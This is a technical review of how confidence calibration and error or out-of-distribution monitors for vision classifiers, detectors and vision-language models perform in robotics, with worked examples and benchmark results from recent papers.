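Engineers can correct a network's confidence without retraining it. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If there are two classes and their logits are 3 apart, the confidence in the leading class is 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or 0.95. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, the temperature T. If T is 2, the logits are 1.5 apart and the confidence falls to 0.82. The leading class still has the larger logit, so the predicted label stays the same.

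A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The engineer picks the value that best fits a set of held-out labelled images, much as conformal prediction takes its threshold from such a set. Two related methods are more flexible. Platt scaling multiplies the logit by one number and adds another. Isotonic regression fits a curve from the raw score to the observed accuracy, requiring only that the curve never falls as the score rises.

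None of these methods adds information about the picture. In the kitchen example, if there were only two classes, a temperature of 2 would lower the score for "plastic cup" from 0.97 to 0.85. It would lower every correct label with a score of 0.97 by the same amount. With two classes, the order of the scores never changes, so the AUROC stays the same. With more classes, the order can shift somewhat.

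### Corrupted images with known answers

Researchers test confidence under changed conditions by digitally altering labelled photographs, adding noise, blur or fog or changing the brightness. The objects stay in place, so the original labels still apply. Hendrycks and Dietterich established this design in 2019, with graded levels of severity. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) used ImageNet-C, which applies the method to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Its 19 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, produced 95 altered test sets.

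Severe corruption can remove what a viewer would need to see, so the label may no longer be a fair answer. In *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023) test detectors at severities 1, 3 and 5. They penalize a detector for rejecting a whole image at severities 1 and 3, but not at severity 5.

Corruption benchmarks leave out every shift that changes the scene itself. Adding fog with software doesn't change which objects are in the picture, so it can't test cases such as a dog on the road or a pedestrian in a winter coat, which Ferreira and colleagues list as separate threats. The corruptions are also cruder than real weather and light. Ferdous imitates glare by multiplying the brightness of the whole photograph by up to three, whereas the sun in the kitchen washed out only the rim of the glass. The benchmarks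 also treat each picture as a separate case, so they cannot show whether a wrong label would last for one frame or twenty.

Hekler and colleagues added two benchmarks that use real photographs instead. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 newer pictures collected by ImageNet's original procedure, and ImageNet-A has 7,500 pictures chosen because an older network, ResNet-50, got them wrong.

### Does calibration survive a shift?

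Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the networks of the time, such as ResNet and DenseNet, were systematically overconfident, as Hekler and colleagues recount. Temperature scaling corrected this on familiar data. According to *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026), Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that a network's uncertainty estimates get worse when the data shift.

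Hekler and colleagues compared three older image classifiers (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). The newer three had been trained on a much larger image collection before ImageNet. On familiar images, they were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2 per cent of the images correctly and had an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer classified 81.8 per cent correctly and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

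As image corruption became more severe, the ECE of the older networks rose, as in the early studies, but the ECE of the newer networks fell even though they made more errors. A shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, so the newer networks, which had been underconfident, became better calibrated. The pattern was similar on ImageNet-V2, where ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on the original test images for the newer networks and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the older ones.

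Temperature scaling is risky for an underconfident network, because a temperature fitted on familiar images can make the network overconfident on degraded ones. For example, a hypothetical network classifies 86 per cent of familiar images correctly, with a mean confidence of 0.77. Fitting a temperature below 1 raises its mean confidence to 0.86. In thick fog, its accuracy drops to 60 per cent. Its mean confidence there would be 0.62 without scaling, but is 0.72 with it. Hekler and colleagues observed this effect with EVA. Temperature scaling increased its ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, and the more flexible methods also left it worse calibrated than no correction did.

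The newer networks' good calibration may not carry over to a robot. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on a smaller set of skin-lesion images and tested them on corrupted images, calibration error again rose along with the error rate. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet comes from training on vast amounts of similar data rather than from the networks' design. A developer who adapts a large pretrained network to a few thousand pictures of warehouse shelves is working in conditions closer to the skin-lesion experiment than to ImageNet.

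### Confidence stated in words

A vision-language model answers questions about images in words. Users can get a confidence score from it by asking it to state a number or by reading the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. For commercial models, the stated number is often the only option because their makers may not release the probabilities.

*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the stated confidence of commercial and open models on exam-style questions about pictures, diagrams and videos. Most of the models were strongly overconfident. On MathVision, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 43 per cent of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.535. If all of that error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 0.97. OpenAI's o3, which can work with the image during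 its reasoning, was right 56 per cent of the time and had an ECE of 0.111. On MMMU-Pro, which mixes subjects, o3 had an ECE of 0.047, compared with 0.321 for GPT-4.1 and 0.392 for the largest Qwen2.5-VL model. But o3's ECE was 0.242 on another mathematical test, and the related o4-mini had an ECE of 0.327 on MathVision.

Xuan and colleagues also gave the models the same problems as both pictures and text. In mathematics, GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.111 with pictures and 0.007 with text. Accuracy was also lower with pictures, and the stated confidence evidently did not fall enough to match. The picture result is more worrying for robots, because they judge nearly everything from images.

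In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous tested how model size affects the two kinds of score. Increasing the model from two to seven billion parameters raised the average AUROC of the word probabilities from 0.80 to 0.98, but that of the stated confidence only from 0.61 to 0.69. Both models stored each parameter in four bits, a form of compression called quantisation that helps a model fit on a small computer. For the smaller model, compression from 16 bits to four lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, but it lowered the AUROC of the word probabilities from 0.95 to 0.80. A developer who checks only accuracy after compressing a robot's model would miss this drop in AUROC.

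He then set each compressed model's confidence threshold so that it answered questions on 90 per cent of the clean photographs, and kept that threshold for the altered ones. Under severe glare, the larger model answered 44 per cent of the questions and got none wrong. The smaller one answered 65 per cent, and its wrong answers made up 12 per cent of all the questions. The larger model's result is encouraging, but it comes from 100 photographs and multiple-choice questions. Even with no errors in 44 answers, its true error rate could be as high as 6 or 7 per cent.

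Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. *VL-Calibration* (2026) has the model state one confidence for what it saw and another for its reasoning. To measure how much an answer depends on the image, the method compares the model's output probabilities for the original picture with those for an altered copy. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested whether the stated confidence depends on the model's earlier description of the picture, by changing parts of that description and comparing the confidence before and after. Before training with *VL-Calibration*, Qwen3-VL-8B's visual confidence stayed nearly the same in roughly 64 to 73 per cent of cases. After training, the share was 70 to 79 per cent, so the stated confidence had become slightly less sensitive to the description.

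Adjusting a model's stated confidence afterwards reduces calibration error on familiar questions. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.199 and 0.180 for Qwen3-VL models with two and eight billion parameters, respectively, on questions about medical images. Isotonic regression reduced both errors to 0.095, which is still large, and the larger model was barely better calibrated than the smaller one. The 2026 results come from models with at most eight billion parameters, and Xuan and colleagues tested models from early 2025, so it remains unclear how the largest current models behave.

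### Why object detectors are harder to calibrate

A classifier gives one label per picture, which is either right or wrong. A detector can return any number of boxes, so researchers must first decide which boxes are right, usually by how much they overlap the true ones. The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) is then computed like the ECE, but with accuracy replaced by precision, the share of predicted boxes that are right.

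This calculation ignores missed objects. Suppose 100 people appear in a set of pictures and a detector draws 50 boxes, each with a confidence of 0.9. If 45 of the boxes are right, the precision is 0.9 and the D-ECE is zero, although the detector has missed 55 people. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) pointed out that measures based only on right and wrong boxes ignore what the network assigned to the background. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) still lists ignoring missed objects as a drawback of the usual evaluation.

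A box can also have the right label but be poorly positioned. Oksuz and colleagues therefore proposed the localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE), which compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average overlap of the correct boxes. If a group of boxes has a precision of 0.9 and the correct ones overlap their objects by 0.7 on average, the confidence should be 0.63. A detector that reports 0.9 for these boxes is well calibrated by D-ECE, but its confidence is 0.27 too high by LaECE.

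*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz et al., 2024) drops the cut-off between right and wrong boxes. In its example street scene, the boxes for two detected cars overlap the true ones by 0.74 and 0.48. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, LaECE treats the second car as a false detection whose confidence should be zero. Under the paper's version, LaECE₀, the confidence should be 0.48, which indicates to the planner that something is there but that the box is inaccurate.

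To account for missed objects, they report an accuracy measure alongside the calibration error. It is the sum of the number of false boxes, the number of missed objects and the position errors of the correct boxes, divided by the total number of false boxes, missed objects and correct boxes. A score of 0 is perfect. In the example with 100 people, if the correct boxes have an average position error of 0.2, the score is (5 + 55 + 9) / 105, or 0.66. This shows that the detector is poor, but it does not provide a warning for any of the 55 missed people.

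Kuzucu and colleagues also found that earlier comparisons depended heavily on details of the evaluation. Most studies computed the D-ECE from boxes with a confidence above 0.3. One of five detectors had the worst calibration at that threshold but the best at 0.7. Some studies had also trained their detectors too briefly. On the Cityscapes street scenes, a training method called Cal-DETR had appeared to reduce the D-ECE of a standard detector from 13.8 to 8.4 percentage points. With longer training on larger images, the standard detector reached 2.9 and Cal-DETR 4.0.

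Their most useful result for robots is that a correction can make calibration worse when it is fitted on pictures from a different source. On COCO, a benchmark of everyday scenes, the uncorrected detector had a D-ECE of 12.8 points. Isotonic regression lowered it to 1.3 when fitted on other COCO pictures, but raised it to 14.2 when fitted on a different collection of everyday photographs. Both collections show ordinary objects, and a person might not notice that they come from different sources. A robot calibrated in a laboratory and sold to thousands of homes faces at least as large a difference.

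Position scores have a further problem with small objects. If the box for a person four pixels wide in a drone image is two pixels too far to the side, it overlaps the true box by only 0.33 and counts as an error. The same shift leaves a box for a car 100 pixels wide with an overlap of 0.96. *Correctness Metric Matters*, which studies tiny people in infrared drone images, therefore trains the confidence against a measure of fit that does not depend on the object's size.

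### Three-dimensional detection in bad weather

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested two 3D detectors of road users, one using six cameras and the other using lidar. They fitted each correction on clean NuScenes data and applied it to data with ten kinds of corruption at three severities. A box counts as correct if its centre is within two metres of the true centre. The D-ECE values below are in percentage points.

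| Correction fitted on clean data | Cameras, clean | Cameras, corrupted | Lidar, clean | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Isotonic regression, one curve for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic regression, one curve per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| One curve per class, adjusted for familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Corruption made every row worse, but fitting a separate curve for each class still cut the error on the corrupted data by about 43 per cent with cameras and by more than two thirds with lidar. NuScenes contains far more cars than bicycles or traffic cones, so a single curve mostly fits the common classes. Correction worked better here than for EVA, where it did harm.

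The last row shows the researchers' own method. The detector describes each candidate object by 256 numbers, and the method adjusts a new detection's confidence according to how common similar descriptions were among correct detections in training. On the corrupted data, this was only slightly better than using separate curves. It helped more when everything was fitted on drives in Boston and tested in Singapore, lowering the D-ECE from 5.1 to 3.6 points. Without any correction, the D-ECE there was 10.1. The version with the best results takes about nine milliseconds per batch of 300 candidates on a data-centre graphics card, and a simpler version with similar results takes 0.6 milliseconds.

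The detectors also output the uncertainty in each box's position, as a range around its centre. Beemelmanns and colleagues checked how often the true centre fell inside ranges that should contain it 10 per cent of the time, 20 per cent and so on. For the camera detector, the expected and actual shares differed by an average of 4.4 percentage points on clean data and 5.1 on corrupted data. Temperature scaling per class reduced these gaps to 1.7 and 3.8. The check covers only boxes already counted as correct, so it excludes any box more than two metres from its object, even if the detector gave that box a narrow range.

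### Ensembles and dropout

Engineers can use several networks instead of correcting one network's confidence. A deep ensemble consists of networks with the same design that start training from different random values. The robot runs all of them and averages their probabilities. Suppose three of five networks label the glass in the kitchen "plastic cup" with a confidence of 0.97, and the other two assign 0.10 to "plastic cup" and 0.90 to "glass". The average for "plastic cup" is 0.62, low enough to make the robot pause before it closes the gripper.

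Monte Carlo dropout imitates this with a single network. Dropout switches off some of the network's units at random, normally only during training. If dropout stays on while the robot runs the same image through the network several times, the answers vary. Schotschneider and colleagues describe how the spread of these answers serves as an estimate of uncertainty.

An ensemble of six networks takes six times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Dropout requires training only one network but still needs repeated runs. If one run takes 50 milliseconds, six in a row take 300, and a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second travels 36 centimetres in that time instead of 6 centimetres. Running the six networks in parallel avoids the delay but needs six times the computing hardware.

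Beemelmanns and colleagues found that the extra computation did not improve calibration on familiar data. With the camera detector, six networks had a D-ECE of 9.1 points and six dropout runs had 9.5, compared with 8.6 for the single uncorrected network. The ensemble also lowered average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 38.3 to 33.2. The results are difficult to merge because each network returns its own set of boxes, and the program has to decide which of them refer to the same object. In crowded scenes, it merged the boxes of neighbouring traffic cones. Classifier ensembles do not have this problem, since their networks all give probabilities for the same list of classes.

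Beemelmanns and colleagues did not run the ensemble or dropout on the corrupted data, so their results don't show how much either would help in rain or snow. Any gain would depend on how much the averaged predictions disagree. Networks that start from different random values may extrapolate differently to a snowy road, which lowers their average confidence. But networks trained on the same pictures can also share an error, and their average confidence then stays as high as that of a single network.

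### Conditions missing from the benchmark

These experiments show developers how far they can trust the scores on average, but only in the conditions tested. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous darkened the food photographs in three steps. At the second step, the two-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL was still right 92 per cent of the time, and its word probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.92. A developer who stopped testing there would have had good reason to use those probabilities to flag errors. At the third step, accuracy fell to 22 per cent, slightly below the rate expected from guessing among four options. The model's stated confidence was still 0.87 and its word probabilities had barely fallen, but their AUROC was only 0.62.

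Temperature scaling made calibration worse in the darkest pictures. The best temperature on clean pictures was 0.5, which raises confidence, and it reduced the ECE on those pictures from 0.090 to 0.002. In the darkest pictures, the same temperature raises a score of 0.87 to about 0.98, and the ECE increased from 0.650 to 0.756.

How badly the model fails in the dark is uncertain. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous reports an accuracy of 60 per cent for the same model at the same level of darkness. The collapse in the first experiment may therefore depend partly on the prompt or another detail of the set-up. But the earlier test of commercial models by Borszukovszki and colleagues, which Ferdous took as his starting point, could not have revealed a failure of any size in darkness, because it covered only noise, blur and compression.

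Ferdous recommends checking image quality before an image reaches the model. A brightness check would stop the darkest photographs, but its designer would have to already suspect that darkness was a problem.

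## Benchmark experiments on monitors that flag errors and unfamiliar inputs

Many monitors, unlike a brightness check, do not need a list of expected problems. Some look for inputs unlike the training data, called out-of-distribution inputs, and others look for wrong outputs. A monitor can do one of these tasks well and the other badly, though papers often treat them as a single task.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

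| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | A drinking glass in even daylight, labelled "glass" | A common type of glass, labelled "plastic cup" |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A truck lying on its side, labelled "truck" | A dog crossing the road, labelled "pedestrian" by a network that has no category for dogs |

A monitor for unfamiliar input should flag the truck and the dog, while a monitor for errors should flag the mislabelled glass and the dog. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 pictures, of which 900 are familiar and labelled correctly, 40 are familiar and labelled wrongly, and 60 are unfamiliar, half of them labelled correctly. A perfect detector of unfamiliar input raises 60 alarms. If it is used to detect errors, 30 of those alarms are false, and it catches only 30 of the 70 errors.

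In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that safety depends on finding errors, and that researchers should judge monitors only by how well they do this. One reason they give is that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliar input begins. When they brightened the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94 per cent on the originals to 80 per cent at a brightness factor of two, 55 per cent at three and 38 per cent at four. Any of these steps could count as the start of unfamiliar input, whereas researchers can tell whether a label is wrong for any picture with a known answer.

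Guérin and colleagues also tested how much safety a perfect detector of unfamiliar input would provide. Such a detector is easy to simulate in a benchmark, because the researcher knows which collection each picture came from. They did this for 27 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar collections and two network designs. When the unfamiliar pictures showed objects outside the network's categories, the median detection rate for errors was below 93 per cent. It was lower still when the unfamiliar pictures were altered versions of familiar ones.

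Such benchmarks overstate the share of a robot's errors that a detector of unknown objects would catch, because they contain so many unfamiliar pictures. A network that classifies 93 per cent of 10,000 familiar pictures correctly makes 700 errors. If a test adds 10,000 pictures of unknown objects, the network gets all of those wrong too. A detector that flags every unknown object and no familiar one then catches 10,000 of the 10,700 errors, or 93 per cent. If a robot using the same network meets only 100 unknown objects among 10,000 familiar ones, it makes 800 errors, and the detector catches 100 of them, or 12.5 per cent.

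Detecting unfamiliar inputs has the advantage of needing no examples of errors. A developer can measure errors only on labelled pictures, and a robot in a new warehouse has none. When an object fits none of the network's categories, detecting that it is unfamiliar also detects an error, because any label the network gives it is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues, a team that includes Guérin, agree that monitors should be judged by the errors they find, but still test them on each kind of unfamiliar input, since a monitor may find errors in fog and miss them in snow.

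They add that the cause of an alarm affects what the robot should do next. If the robot has no category for the object, it should not rely on a second attempt for a better answer. Looking at the dog from another side will never produce the label "dog", but looking at the glass again might well correct the error.

### The maximum-softmax baseline

The simplest error monitor takes the classifier's largest softmax probability as its confidence and raises an alarm if this is below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed in 2017 that this method separates right from wrong answers much better than chance, and most later papers use it as their baseline. With a threshold of 0.8, a picture that gets 0.55 for "cup" and 0.40 for "glass" triggers the alarm, but the monitor misses the glass in the glare because the classifier labelled it "plastic cup" with a probability of 0.97.

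Several variants use the same outputs. Entropy also reflects how the remaining 0.45 is spread over the other classes. The maximum-logit score uses the largest logit directly, without applying softmax. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 3 and 0 give the same confidence, 0.95, as logits of 13 and 10. If unfamiliar objects tend to produce small logits for every class, softmax discards information that could help detect them.

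In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues measured the softmax baseline on six image datasets. On unaltered test images, its AUROC for detecting errors was between 0.87 and 0.94 with convolutional networks and between 0.80 and 0.96 with a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

They also found that rounding can make the baseline perform worse. A very confident network gives many pictures a probability so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, and the monitor can no longer rank those pictures. For the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.949 with 64-bit numbers, 0.859 with the usual 32 bits and 0.693 with 16 bits, although the classifier's labels stayed the same. Robots often run networks at reduced precision to save time, so their developers could easily mistake this rounding problem for a flaw in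 the method. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits, or dividing them by a temperature, before applying softmax.

### Distance to the training examples

A feature-distance monitor uses the output of the layer just before the logits. In a typical classifier, this output is a few hundred numbers, called features, that summarize the picture. Pictures of the same kind usually have similar features, so a picture is suspicious if its features are far from those of all familiar pictures.

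Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, uses a simple version with 512 features. The method takes 1,000 labelled pictures that the classifier did not train on and keeps those it labelled correctly, 931 in this case. It rescales each feature so that all of them vary by about the same amount, and averages the features of each class to get a centre for that class. For a new picture, it computes the distance to the centre of the class that the network predicted:

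distance = √( (1/512) × Σ (feature − centre)² )

If every rescaled feature differs from the centre by 2, the distance is 2. The monitor raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a chosen threshold. More complex versions account for features that vary together (the Mahalanobis distance) or measure the distance to the nearest training pictures instead of to a centre. Another monitor, Outside-the-Box, stores the smallest and largest values of each feature in training and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range.

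A monitor's performance also depends on which pictures define "normal". A classifier that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures, and the features of such pictures tend to be outliers that stretch the stored ranges. When they built a basic Outside-the-Box monitor without these pictures, its average detection rate rose from 75 to 77 per cent, and the share of its alarms that were correct stayed at 68 per cent.

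Distance was worse than softmax at finding errors in Gogulapati's experiment. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 708 of which the network misclassified, the AUROC was 0.923 for softmax and 0.822 for distance. A formula that combined softmax, entropy and distance reached only 0.881, so adding distance made the monitor worse. With thresholds chosen for the same safety target, entropy alone and the combined score both caught about 75 per cent of the errors, but the false-alarm rate was about 11 per cent for entropy and 15 per cent for the combined score. This is weak evidence because it comes from one training run on one dataset. It fits the kitchen example, though, because a glass that the network mistakes for a cup probably lies close to the centre for cups.

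*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check for aircraft, which first identifies the features that the network relies on to work out its answer, then discards the answer if they are absent. The check is meant to catch a picture that passes every test of its pixels but still produces a confident answer without any of those features.

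### Reconstruction error, one frame and many

An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the picture from the list. Developers train it on the same kind of pictures as the robot's classifier, but without labels. It learns to store what varies between familiar pictures, such as the position of a cup, and to rebuild the rest from what those pictures have in common. An unfamiliar picture contains details that the short list can't hold, so the rebuilt picture differs from the original. The monitor averages the squared differences between their pixels and raises an alarm if the average is large.

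This monitor does not use the classifier's answer. It gives an overturned truck the same score whether the classifier labels it "truck" or "building", so it can only detect unfamiliar input. It may also miss a wrong label caused by a small detail, such as the washed-out rim of a glass, because the detail covers few pixels and adds little to the average.

A single high score may come from a passing reflection, so a robot with a video camera can add up the evidence over several frames. One standard way is to keep a running sum that adds each frame's error minus a fixed allowance and never falls below zero. Suppose familiar frames have an error of about 1.0, frames in heavy rain have 2.0, the allowance is 1.5, and the monitor raises the alarm when the sum reaches 2. One odd frame with an error of 2.5 lifts the sum to 1.0, and two ordinary frames bring it back to zero. In rain, the sum grows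 by 0.5 per frame and triggers the alarm at the fourth frame. At ten frames a second, this steadier alarm gives 0.3 seconds less warning than one triggered by the first rainy frame.

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020, cited in Guérin et al.) used an autoencoder to detect abnormal rain in simulated driving. A later autoencoder monitor (listed in Schotschneider et al.) was tested on images of handwritten digits, clothes and single objects, which are far simpler than scenes of a street or a kitchen.

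### A second network that predicts errors

Developers can also train a monitor directly on the classifier's successes and failures. ConfidNet, which Corbière and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a small network attached to a trained classifier. It learns to predict the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct class. When the classifier labelled the glass "plastic cup" with 0.97, it might have given the correct class 0.02, and ConfidNet should learn to output 0.02 for that picture. In use, when the correct class is unknown, a low estimate from ConfidNet triggers the alarm.

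Such a network could in principle catch confident errors, which the softmax baseline misses by construction. But it needs examples of them to learn from, and a well-trained classifier makes very few errors on its own training pictures. Guérin and colleagues counted only 127 in 50,000. The training pictures also provide no examples of errors caused by conditions they don't include.

### Elaborate methods against the baseline

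Each family of methods had its own tests until Jaeger and colleagues compared the families on a common set. They used photographs, house numbers and medical images, and tested the methods on unaltered images, digitally corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and entirely new classes.

Jaeger and colleagues also measured success differently, using the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) instead of AUROC. AUROC measures only how well a monitor separates right from wrong answers, but some methods also alter the classifier, so each monitor has a different set of errors to find. A method that makes the classifier commit many obvious errors could get an excellent AUROC. To calculate AURC, the researcher accepts pictures one at a time, from the monitor's highest confidence to its lowest, notes the error rate among those accepted so far, and averages these rates. If four pictures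 are ranked right, right, wrong, right, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is 0.146. If the wrong one were last, the average would be 0.0625. Both fewer errors and better sorting lower the score.

The table gives the AURC multiplied by 1,000 for convolutional networks, and lower values are better. The dropout column uses softmax probabilities averaged over 50 runs per image.

| Test pictures | Softmax | Softmax with dropout | ConfidNet |
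|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 81.4 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100, unaltered | 70.2 | 67.0 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 289 | 269 | 290 |
| Wild animals, unaltered | 62.3 | 52.6 | 143 |
| Wild animals, shifted | 69.5 | 65.9 | 144 |
| Tissue samples, unaltered | 10.1 | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Tissue samples, shifted | 143 | 151 | 132 |

ConfidNet was the best of the three on tissue samples, but its score on the wild animals was more than twice the baseline's. No method from the literature beat the softmax scores across the whole range of tests. The original ConfidNet paper had reported a better AUROC than dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result. But dropout left fewer silent errors because it also made the classifier more accurate. Dropout's 50 runs per picture would usually be too slow for a robot, so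 plain softmax is the realistic competitor.

The Mahalanobis distance outperformed softmax only on the kind of input it was designed to detect. With the Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100, it scored 21.4 on unaltered pictures, compared with 14.2 for softmax, and 83.4 on corrupted ones, compared with 69.0 (lower is better). When the test added objects from CIFAR-10, which the network had no categories for, the distance scored 219 and softmax scored 238.

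More recent comparisons have mostly confirmed this division of labour. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) ranked 22 scores. For errors on familiar pictures, scores computed from the softmax probabilities ranked highest with both a convolutional network and a Vision Transformer. For unfamiliar pictures, the best score depended on the network and on how much the pictures differed from the training classes. With the convolutional network, raw-logit scores ranked highest when the difference was small, and scores based on the geometry of the features did relatively better as it grew. With the transformer, a score based on reconstructing the picture's features, rather than its pixels, did well. The monitor keeps only the main directions in which the training features vary, rebuilds the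 new picture's features from those, and measures how far the result is from the original features.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a predictor that uses measurements of a network's features to recommend in advance a shortlist of scores suited to that network. When transferred from one convolutional design to another, the predictor reduced the average shortfall from the best available score by 55 to 80 per cent, compared with always using the strongest single score. On fine-tuned transformers and on 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well as the predictor's.

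*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier evaluations that elaborate scores rarely find errors better than simple ones. *RAT* (2025), by contrast, reports better results than the baseline on many benchmarks. It scores a picture by how much an attacker would have to alter it to change the label, on the idea that a wrong label is often easy to overturn. ConfidNet also did better than the baseline in its own paper, so independent tests of the RAT score would be more informative than further good results from the paper that proposed it.

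### Features from large pretrained models

Developers can now build a monitor using features from a model other than the classifier it monitors. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled pictures, were trained on far more varied images than most robots' classifiers. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) used features from such models to measure how far new pictures lie from their nearest neighbours among familiar ones. Features from both models detected unfamiliar pictures much better than features from ImageNet training alone.

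The paper reports FPR95, which usually means the share of unfamiliar pictures that a monitor wrongly accepts when it is set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. On one test with closely related categories, FPR95 was 17.23 per cent with DINOv2 and 29.87 per cent with CLIP. With DINOv2, the monitor therefore detected about 83 per cent of the unfamiliar pictures. That rate would be useful to a robot, but it refers to unfamiliar objects, not to errors.

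*To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) found that plain softmax detected CLIP's classification errors better than raw-logit scores and other detectors of unfamiliar input did. Adding a score for the new image's similarity to other images, computed from DINOv2 features, raised AUROC by 4.78 per cent and improved FPR95 by 15.63 per cent on average over the strongest competitor. Gogulapati's combination had worsened results, perhaps because his distance reused the features from which the classifier had already computed its answer. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with text, so comparing it with other images adds evidence that CLIP had not used.

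Detectors built on large pretrained models still perform worse when conditions change. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested CLIP-based detectors of unknown objects on ordinary images and then on images with changed style or conditions. Every method's AUROC fell significantly on the second test, but the ranking of the methods stayed largely the same. A developer can therefore use the easier test to choose a method, but not to predict how well it will work in changed conditions such as rain.

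### Tuning the alarm on known failures

AUROC evaluates a monitor without fixing a threshold, but a robot needs one to use the monitor. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers tune the threshold on known threats and the monitor then encounters a different one. The study tested combinations of three image datasets, two network designs and four monitors, including softmax and the Mahalanobis distance. Each combination was tested against nine threats: three sets of unknown objects, three kinds of image alteration and three kinds of deliberate attack.

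The paper compares four ways of tuning the threshold for each threat: on familiar pictures alone, with examples of that threat added, with examples of the other eight threats added, and on everything together. Monitors did best when tuned with examples of the actual threat, and significantly worse without them. Many published results have this undisclosed advantage, because researchers often split one test set in two, tune on one half and report results on the other. The paper compares average ranks, so it shows that performance drops without such examples, but not by how many percentage points.

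Adding the eight other threats was no substitute, because the best threshold tuned with them was no better than the best one tuned on familiar pictures alone. Dang and colleagues suggest that unrelated threats scatter the scores too widely. A blurred picture that the network still labels correctly and an attack that barely changes the pixels pull the threshold in opposite directions. A warehouse developer who expects fog should therefore include it when tuning the threshold, but adding every available corruption could make the monitor worse at handling an unexpected reflection.

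The measure used to tune a monitor also matters. A common choice is the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. If 80 per cent of the tuning pictures are errors, a monitor that rejects everything has an F1 of 0.89. In 116 of 864 trials, tuning by F1 produced a monitor that rejected every picture. Dang and colleagues got more balanced thresholds by using the square root of the product of the detection rate and the share of correct outputs accepted, which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

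Gogulapati's thresholds came with a statistical guarantee on the error rate among accepted pictures, provided that future pictures come from the same source. His procedure examined 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, so each had to pass a very strict test. By its formula, a threshold can be certified for a 5 per cent error rate with 95 per cent certainty only if it accepts at least 171 labelled pictures without error, and more are needed if any are wrong. With 250 labelled pictures, neither distance nor the three-part combination yielded a threshold that met this requirement. A developer who fixes one threshold beforehand needs only 59 accepted pictures, all error-free, for the same certainty.

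### Monitoring batches instead of single pictures

A robot's error rate can double from 5 to 10 per cent without any single picture looking unusual. The change is visible only across a batch of pictures. Guérin and colleagues note that a batch can be clearly defined as unfamiliar if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. Without labels, the robot can't measure that accuracy directly, but it can test whether the new batch differs from the old one, an approach that Rabanser and colleagues studied in 2019.

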